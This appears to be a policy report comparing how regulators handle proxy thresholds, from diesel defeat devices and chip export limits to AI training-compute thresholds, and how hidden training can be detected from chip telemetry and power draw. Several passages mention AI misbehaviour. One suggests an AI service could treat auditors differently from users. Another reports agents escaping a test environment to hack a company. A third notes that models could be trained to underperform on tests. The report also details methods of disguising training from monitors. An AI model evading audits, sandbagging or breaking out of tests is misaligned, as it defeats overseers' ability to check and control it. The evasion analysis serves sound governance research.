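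Use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s, which offset the fall. Koper and colleagues attribute this to an exemption for existing magazines. At least 25 million were available in 1995, and importers brought in another 4.7 million by 2000. The limit therefore had little chance to work before the evaluation. The researchers expected the ban's effect on gun violence to be small at best, even with more time. In one city's handgun attacks, only 3% of shootings involved more than 10 shots, and these accounted for almost 5% of the people hit.

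In 1998 the Clinton administration banned imports of 58 more rifle models because they could take large magazines made for military rifles. This moved the import rule towards a feature that affects what the gun can do. Congress let the 1994 ban expire in September 2004. Some states kept or passed their own bans, and California and New York reduced the number of features that make a rifle illegal from two to one. Manufacturers then sold "featureless" rifles in those states.

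### Car exhaust and the laboratory test

European and American regulators limit the nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust, which damage the lungs. Until 2017, European approval of a new car depended on a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers at a published schedule of speeds. American certification worked in much the same way. The laboratory emissions reading served as the signature for the target, which was pollution on the road.

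Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The emission controls worked fully during tests and much less on the road. Buyers noticed nothing because the car drove as they expected. Running the controls all the time would have used more fuel or cleaning fluid and worn parts faster, while evading the test required little more than some extra code. An AI service could in principle do the same by treating auditors differently from ordinary users.

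Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014 in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit of 0.043 g/km, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the limit in a California government laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel car could do so.

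Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. In September 2015 the company admitted the deception, which affected about 11 million cars worldwide. American and European law had long banned such "defeat devices", but the bans did little while officials tested cars only under conditions the software recognised.

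The problem extended beyond Volkswagen. In 2014 the same research organisation measured 15 modern diesel cars from several makers and found that their road emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. Not all of these cars needed to recognise the test, because a car tuned for the speeds and temperatures of a known test can do well on it and still do badly under other conditions.

The European Union added a road test, which became compulsory for new car models in September 2017. A car fitted with portable instruments drives for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways. The legal limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 mg/km, but the road test at first allowed 2.1 times as much (168 mg/km). The multiple fell to 1.5 in 2020 and to 1.43 soon afterwards, then to 1.1 for new models in 2023. Part of this allowance was for measurement error, since portable instruments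 are less precise than a laboratory and traffic varies between trips.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the allowance in court, arguing that it weakened the legal limit. They won in 2018, but a higher court overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case. The road test also excludes trips when the weather is too hot or cold or the road is too high, so it doesn't cover some ordinary driving.

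### Computer chips below the threshold

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, began to require a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The exchange rate matters because the chips that train a large AI model have to share results constantly.

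The A100, a chip made by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached both thresholds. Within weeks Nvidia announced a version it could legally sell to Chinese customers, the A800, which had the same computing speed but a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In March 2023 it did the same with the newer H100, cutting the data rate from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second in the version for China, the H800.

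The lower data rate somewhat reduced the work the chips could do, because they spent more time waiting for data, but skilled engineers could recover much of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which performed close to the leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800 chips. Its programmers arranged the work so that the chips calculated and exchanged data at the same time. The data rate therefore affected what the chips could do, but less than the rule's drafters had assumed.

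In October 2023, the agency dropped the data-rate threshold and required a licence for any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more. The new rule also covered slower data-centre chips that had high performance for their size, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to replace a large one. The revised rule applied to both the A800 and the H800.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a processing performance of about 2,370, just below the new rule's threshold of 2,400. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's computing speed for AI training, but its memory was faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model answers questions, so the H20 was good for running models despite being weak for training them. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned in December 2023 that she would control any chip redesigned around the threshold "the very next day", but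 the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025. It then also required one for other chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speed.

Policy has since moved towards allowing more sales. The government agreed in the summer of 2025 to license the H20 again. In January 2026 the agency began considering applications case by case for much stronger chips, with a processing performance of up to 21,000 and a memory speed of up to 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, falls within these limits. The thresholds now combine the 2023 rule's performance measure with memory speed, which that rule left out.

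### What the four responses cost

In these cases, regulators widened the class, regulated the effect, tested in ordinary use or revised the threshold. Each response reduces legal certainty (how easily people can tell beforehand whether a rule applies to them) and increases over-inclusion (how many harmless cases the rule covers).

| Response | Main example | Legal certainty | Over-inclusion | What can still escape |
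|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the class | Fentanyl-related substances | High | High, with thousands of untested substances | Drugs from another chemical family |
| Regulate the effect | UK Act of 2016 | Low until courts have ruled | Very high without exemptions | Very little on paper, but sales move out of sight |
| Test in ordinary use | European road test | Moderate, as results vary | Low | Pollution outside the test's conditions |
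| Revise the threshold | Chip rule of 2023 | High until the next revision | Depends on the level | Products just below the new line |

Widening the class works best if the regulator can describe in advance the changes makers are likely to try. The fentanyl definition does this for one family of molecules, but it also covers some that may be harmless or medically useful. Companies that screen DNA orders by their similarity to known dangerous sequences also have to anticipate such changes. In 2025, researchers showed that AI-redesigned sequences could escape the screening software, and its developers issued a patch that caught most of them.

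A rule that bans an effect also covers any substitute that produces it, but somebody has to prove the effect. Proving a drug's effect takes experts, and a shopkeeper cannot do it. Britain could accept such a broad definition partly because the exempt products, such as coffee and medicines, were familiar and few in kind. Exemptions would be harder to write for a ban on a broad effect of a new technology, because most of the technology's legitimate uses might not exist yet.

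Road tests are the most accurate of the four because they measure pollution close to where it does harm. They were possible because exhaust is easy to collect and an hour or two of driving produces enough of it. Similarly, the athlete's passport relies on the body showing a drug's effect within weeks. Testing in ordinary use is much harder when the harm is rare or too dangerous to allow during a test.

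Revising a threshold is quick and keeps the rule simple. But a company that invests in a redesign cannot know how long the result will stay legal, and a lower threshold also covers products it was not aimed at. For instance, the 2023 chip rule stopped ordinary sales of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, to China, where Nvidia replaced it with a slightly slower version. The regulator also always responds after a redesign has appeared. Nvidia announced the A800 about eleven months before the 2023 revision and the H800 about seven months before it, and the H20 was on sale for about a year before the licence requirement of 2025.

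Regulators rarely replaced the old rule entirely. European cars must still pass the laboratory test as well as the road test, and Britain still bans the most harmful drugs by name or structure. To escape both rules, a maker has to defeat two different measurements, which is usually harder than defeating one.

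## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable AI models usually identify them by training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Like the threshold for computer chips, a compute threshold is simple to state, and a developer can tell in advance whether a planned model will cross it. But compute is only a stand-in for what the model can do.

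### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model's safety and meet extra security and documentation requirements.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these "frontier developers" must publish a report on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

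New York also uses a threshold of 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026), and Illinois has passed a similar law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that discourages states from regulating AI. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53, which was still in force in November 2026.

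The lowest thresholds come from a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 to prevent the early creation of superintelligent AI. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises its terms and those of the other rules.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety evaluation, notification, security duties | In force |
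| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports, incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government | In effect from October 2023 to January 2025, then revoked |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for fine-tuning | Ban, with monitoring of training from 10^22 | Proposal only |

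### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more.

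Covenant-72B, a language model that participants trained together over the internet, has 72.7 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens of training data. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12), or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the proposed treaty's limit, a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's.

An inspector can check a developer's reported training compute against its hardware. Meta trained its Llama 3.1-405B model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, these chips perform about 5.6 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) a day, so they would need about 68 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reported. To understate its compute, a developer would have to misreport both the model and the chips.

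Rahman lists figures for several well-known models. Those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The case for a compute threshold rests on three premises:

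- Training compute tracks capability.
- A regulator can measure it before the model's release.
- A developer cannot reduce it without losing capability.

If all three were true, training compute would be a function-tied feature, and the thresholds would be hard to avoid.

### Does compute track capability?

Among models built with the same methods, it does. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a language model's average error in predicting text, L, closely follows an equation of the form

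L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The error falls as the model or its training data grows, and both increase compute. For a given amount of compute, the best results come from balancing the two, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who trains a model that is too small on too much data gets a worse model for the same number of operations.

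Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance, by about threefold each year according to one estimate that Rahman uses. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, the threshold the American order set that month, would have taken about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, well below the European threshold.

The gains may vary with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many new techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. A developer far below the frontier would therefore gain less than the average suggests. This does little to help lawmakers who set a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26, since runs just below it are already large.

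DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the leading American models despite the chip rules, used only a third of the compute that would have triggered the EU's presumption. More recently, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes training after the first stage and calls it bad news for treaties that rely on compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more. Even so, California's threshold seems to exclude some models that were at or near the frontier when they came out.

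Another objection is that compute has little to do with how people use a model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that regulators choose compute and model size because these are easy to define and measure, and because general-purpose models have few other features in common. The same model can write children's stories, screen job applicants or produce insecure software, and its training compute does not predict which harms will result. The objection is strong for harms like unfair hiring, which even a small model can cause, but weaker for abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, which have tended to improve as models become more capable in general.

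### Can a regulator measure it before release?

Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so they know before a run starts roughly how much compute it will use. This lets SB 53 cover a company as soon as it begins training, whereas test results require a model to test.

Regulators still have to decide which computation counts toward a model's training total. Developers now do a lot of training after the first stage, may use other models to generate the training data, and run many experiments that never lead to a product. Two honest developers could report quite different totals for the same work unless a standard specifies which operations to include.

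A bigger difficulty is that training may not end at release. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", and a developer could let a model keep learning from the work it does for customers. If Covenant-72B trained on another billion tokens every day, it would add about 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP daily. Its total would take more than three years to reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 and about 60 years to reach the EU's threshold.

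The model's abilities could change much sooner, because fine-tuning needs little data. Some systems also store notes from past tasks and retrieve them later, which improves their work without any training compute. California requires a new report before a large developer deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model. That rule suits occasional updates, but a model that learns continuously has no obvious point at which the modification becomes substantial.

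### Training spread over many small sites

All of this assumes the regulator knows the training is happening. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide because of its size and power use. The proposed treaty would also require registration of much smaller groups of chips, anything above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simulation to estimate whether a developer could stay below that limit by splitting one training run among many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines.

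In a normal training run, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for several steps, then combine the changes from all the copies. This greatly reduces the data the sites have to exchange.

It also wastes compute in two ways. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so combining them loses some of the progress each has made. And because a small site can hold only a small model, the developer has to train that model on far more data than is efficient. Rahman represents these losses by two factors between 0 and 1:

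- single-site equivalent = operations performed × η
- quality-adjusted compute = single-site equivalent × χ

For a run that counts as 10^26 FLOP, η is about 0.39 and χ about 0.21. The sites would have to perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to match a single-site run of 10^26, and the resulting model would be only as good as one from an efficient run of about 2.1 × 10^25.

| Threshold passed | Estimated hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
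|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed treaty) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that developers could use distributed training to evade all three rules. But at the two higher thresholds, the loss of quality removes most of the reason to do so. A developer that spent $3.8 billion to hide a run from California would get a model no better than one it could have trained openly in one data centre, with about a fifth of the compute at which SB 53 applies. The same is true of the $31 million run and the EU threshold. To get a better model than it could train openly below the EU threshold, the developer would need a run closer to the one Rahman simulates at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which has a quality-adjusted value of 1.2 × 10^25 and needs $441 million of hardware. Rahman notes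 that the adjustment is too harsh on moderately overtrained models, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

Present laws also give companies little incentive to avoid regulation by distributing their training. At 10^25 FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place, or roughly $20 million more. By one estimate, complying with the AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems. Few companies would accept the extra cost and the risk of a fine to avoid complying. A treaty that banned such a model altogether would create a much stronger incentive, and its threshold is the cheapest to exceed.

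The estimates become less certain as the runs get larger. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, used little more than a third of the compute of the smallest run in the table. Rahman took the simulation's main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times that number. Under more cautious assumptions, one of the largest simulated runs loses a further 49% of its quality-adjusted compute. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and can keep the operation secret for up to two years. However, Covenant-72B did better than several of the simulation's original assumptions.

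Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states:

| Countermeasure | Against non-state developers | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of sites with a lot of chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
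| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four measures. A registry is effective because spreading out a training run takes more chips in total, although chips already in use cannot report their location. More sites make whistleblowing more likely, because people have to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one. Registering sites by their memory as well as their speed would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half. None of the measures is rated highly against a state, so a treaty would also depend on intelligence agencies.

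### Can a developer cut compute and keep the capability?

A developer can often cut compute without losing capability by building on somebody else's work, but not if it trains everything itself with the best known methods. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos of ways to stay below a threshold. Three of these are fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of it and enlarging it. Most of the compute in the final system then comes from an earlier training run, possibly by another company.

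A law could count the compute used to train an existing model toward the total of a developer who adapts it. But a small firm that adapted a large public model to answer customers' questions would then face the same duties as the company that built the model.

Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) is harder to handle this way, because the new model contains no part of the old one. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points to distilled models that score nearly as well as their peers on relevant tests. Somebody still has to train the stronger model first, so a compute threshold can apply to the company that reaches a new capability, but it does much less to restrict the companies that follow.

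Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a method that needs no extra training. A developer can use more compute at inference, when the model is in use, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might require only 10^24 FLOP of training with enough compute at inference. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

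Making many attempts at one task can take fairly little compute. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each by a model the size of Covenant-72B would take about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly one part in 330,000 of what its training took. Making that many attempts for each customer would be expensive for a company with millions of them, but somebody with a single valuable target could afford it. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as when a program either breaks into a computer or fails to.

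Ansari found that neither the AI Act nor the revoked American order bases any duty on the amount of compute used at inference. Nor does the British government's voluntary approach. Software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to carry out long tasks can also make it more capable without adding to its training compute.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, with later tests deciding the safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, similarly says that compute can work as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy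 Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the report would combine compute with other measures, including a model's test performance and its number of commercial users. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for screening but insufficient alone.

If a compute threshold triggers only testing, covering some harmless models is a minor problem. The developer of a model that turns out to be mediocre has lost only the cost of some tests. The threshold also covers few models. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 at the scale of GPT-4 by 2025, and a regulator could reasonably have examined all of them.

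Using a compute threshold as a filter for closer tests doesn't answer the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous models, because the models it misses never get those tests. Suppose 10 of 200 new models have a dangerous ability, and the threshold selects 30 models, including 7 of the 10. Perfect testing of those 30 would still leave 3 dangerous models unexamined. A regulator who relies on a filter should therefore set the threshold low and lower it further as methods improve. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring in GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-5, but not DeepSeek-V3.

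The defence also assumes that closer testing follows. Under the AI Act it does, but SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The problem was the law's definition of an incident, since it requires reports only of incidents that involve death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

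In November 2026, a panel Newsom had appointed recommended mandatory testing by independent auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Such testing would make California's threshold work more like the filter its defenders describe.

### Defining models by what they can do

The most direct alternative is to name the capability in the law. The AI Act already allows this, since the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk if tests show "high impact capabilities", regardless of its training compute. Such a rule would cover distilled models and models that rely on heavy computation at inference.

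But Yew and colleagues warn that developers could choose capability tests on which their models look unimpressive, or train a model to do badly on purpose. Wang and colleagues add that a general-purpose model is hard to test even when the developer is honest, because there is no single task to judge it on. The results also arrive only after the developer has paid for the training, when it may already be using the model internally.

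OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure between compute and capability in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p_i)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. The score improves when a developer finds a more efficient training method, even if training compute stays the same.

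Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, supports the idea but describes its weaknesses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and on which test text is used, so companies are hard to compare. Perplexity also measures only the first stage of training. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 but, by OpenAI's figures, scored little better, because most of the progress in the almost three years between them came from later training and from having models reason at length before they answer.

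### Regulating the company

A law can also apply to developers based on their size or spending, and then cover everything they build. American bills often add a revenue or cost threshold to the compute threshold, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 adds a $500 million revenue test, which narrows the law because a company must first have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

A law triggered by revenue or research spending alone would also cover a company's distilled models, its internal systems and any model that keeps learning after release. A company can't easily give up $500 million of revenue to escape a rule. It could try to split into smaller firms, but SB 53 makes this harder by counting affiliates' revenue.

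Revenue is a weak proxy because it measures commercial success rather than capability. A well-funded laboratory may have no product for years, and a government project may never have one. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could be well above the threshold before the heavier duties begin. If revenue were the only test, a retailer with large revenues and a few small models would be a false positive.

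Spending on AI research would be a closer indicator, though companies have some freedom in classifying their costs. Newsom's panel recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That figure would cover the whole company's activity and might reveal rapid progress before any single model crossed a threshold. California has not yet decided which companies to cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

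### Legal avoidance under the AI Act

Developers can also escape a rule by changing how the law classifies them. Yew and colleagues examined the AI Act for what legal scholars call "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They considered only such conduct that would be financially worthwhile.

They found loopholes at three levels. A company might avoid the Act entirely, for instance by having a person outside the EU make the final decision based on an AI system's output. It might claim an exemption for scientific research or open-source software while sharing little of value. Or it might accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties. It could do this by staying below 10^25 FLOP, or by marketing a system for schools, which would count as high-risk, as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use.

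There is a precedent from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

Most of Yew and colleagues' examples are predictions. They found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which was still coming into force, and they acknowledge that courts may reject some of the arguments. Still, their analysis suggests that a different trigger might not end avoidance, because company-based rules depend on what counts as an affiliate and capability-based rules depend on what counts as a suitable test. They recommend independent assessments and technical standards for counting operations when training takes place in many locations.

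## Traces of training in power use and chip data

A limit on training compute is hard to enforce if nobody can detect training runs. California and the European Union rely mainly on developers to report their own runs, but rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's reports. A verifier can instead measure the physical effects of training, since chips that are training a model draw current, give off heat and exchange data in a different pattern from chips that are answering users' questions. In 2026 several researchers tested how reliably a verifier could recognise training from this pattern, and what an operator would lose by disguising it. They assumed that the verifier already knew where the chips were.

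### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeats a cycle many times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and measure the error in its output. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and then they update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

Large training runs also pause in every cycle, because the chips have to share their results before any of them can continue. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply, describes chips computing and pausing at almost the same time. When one of Nvidia's H100 chips stops to communicate, its power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds. When tens of thousands of chips do this together, the whole data centre's demand rises and falls, by up to hundreds of megawatts according to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution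 Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026). Engineers were studying these swings before anyone proposed them as evidence for a treaty, because they can destabilise the electricity grid.

Inference has no such steady cycle. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how chips that serve a language model use a lot of power while processing a user's prompt, use less while generating the answer, and at other times wait for work. Requests arrive at irregular times, so different servers mostly peak at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a cloud company's data in which the synchronised peaks of training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, compared with about 21% for inference.

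### Counters built into the chips

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Of the runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

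They used these records to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows from runs that were not used to build it. It identified 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy stayed above 99% when they left out all the data from one chip model and tested the classifier on that model.

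The classifier needs to see how the readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups on one chip and found that 101 of them performed about as many operations per byte of data moved as training does. A classifier given only a single snapshot of the chip's activity would have mistaken these for training.

In each of five rounds, the researchers then devised new disguises, measured how often the current classifier missed them, and retrained it with the new examples. A classifier trained only on ordinary work did badly, and it caught no cases of one disguise. After training on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. The important test for a regulator is a disguise that was not in the training data, and on those the classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average.

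In the last round, the evader could study the inner workings of the previous round's classifier, and this produced the disguises that were hardest to detect. Even after retraining on other examples, the classifier caught only 87% of one family of these disguises and 43% of another. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide (at least 99.6% detection), because exchanging data between chips also leaves traces. However, the largest machine in the study had eight chips, while frontier training runs use tens of thousands.

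All these figures are reliable only if nobody has tampered with the counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity. An operator could replay readings from permitted work while training a model, and no improvement to the classifier would help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume extra hardware, which today's chips lack, to protect the counters and sign their readings. Their method is closer to practical use for cloud companies checking on customers, because customers who rent a chip do not usually control the host.

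Monfared and colleagues tried a method that does not use the counters. They send a chip difficult calculations and time the replies, which come late if the chip is busy with something else. This can indicate that a chip is in use, but gives little idea of what the chip is being used for.

### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by bringing its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The probe sensed the magnetic field of the current, and the equipment sampled it about 10 million times a second in five-second recordings.

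The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 25 kinds of non-AI computing and 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update. The chip spends most of this phase moving data to and from memory, so it draws less power than during the forward and backward passes. Accuracy was still about 95% when the probe took only about 38,000 readings a second.

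Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed a little training into a lot of inference, and the classifier caught only 48% to 88% of those recordings, depending on the model, because it judged each recording as a whole and the weight update took up only about 1% of it. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98%. The researchers chose this rule after seeing the disguise, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the rule would work against a new one.

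All four disguises slowed training. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, training speed fell by 28% to 69%. The same training would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much time or as many chips.

Moving from one chip in a laboratory to a data centre would require a probe at every chip the verifier wanted to watch, protection against tampering, and probably inspectors on site. The classifier may also transfer poorly to other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained on disguised workloads flagged every window of ordinary prompt processing as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of prompt processing, but missed all training that ran alongside inference. The two studies used different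 equipment and models, which may explain part of the failure.

### One meter for a whole building

A single meter on a data centre's supply line would be much easier to install and guard. But it would measure only the combined power of all the chips and the jobs running on them, and would take readings far more slowly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They generated five-minute power records for a site where one large job used 90% of the AI power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The large job was training in half of the records and inference in the others.

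In the simulation, training repeats its cycle roughly once a second. A simple test would look for one frequency that stands out in the power record, but real cycles speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that physicists use to follow faint, wandering signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how far each frequency stands out from the others in each frame. Then it looks for a path through the frames that stays on prominent frequencies without jumping about. The score of a path is

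V = (1/N) × [Σ L_j(k_j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

where N is the number of frames, k_j is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame j, and L_j(k_j) measures how strongly that frequency stands out. The second sum subtracts a penalty of 1 for every step of 0.0625 cycles per second between frames. If the best path scores above a threshold, the site is flagged. The researchers set this threshold, about 0.91, so that 1% of innocent five-minute windows would exceed it.

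When training was not disguised, the method caught at least 96% of training windows, even when the cycle wandered widely. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the cycle was steady but only 23% after moderate wandering. A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With averages over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because each average covered both the busy and the quiet part of a typical cycle.

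Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the method caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. Only disguises that made the cycle extremely irregular hid a large share. The most successful version hid 73% of five-minute windows. It kept the chips just as busy, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same error, or 81% more after careful retuning. Another version hid 55% of windows and needed 267% more. Nobody knows whether the increase in compute would be similar for a frontier model, which may be tens of thousands of times larger.

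### False alarms over a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. If the windows were independent, the chance of a day without any would be 0.99^288, or about 6%. A verifier that sent inspectors after every alarm would therefore visit nearly every site every day.

The remedy is to judge a whole run, using all its windows together. Suppose that the verifier acts only if a site sets off at least ten alarms in a day:

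| Site | Windows flagged | Average alarms a day | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 1% | 2.9 | 0.08% |
| Training, extremely well hidden | 2% | 5.8 | 7% |
| Training, very well hidden | 5% | 14.4 | 91% |
| Training, hidden in 73% of windows | 27% | 78 | Almost 100% |
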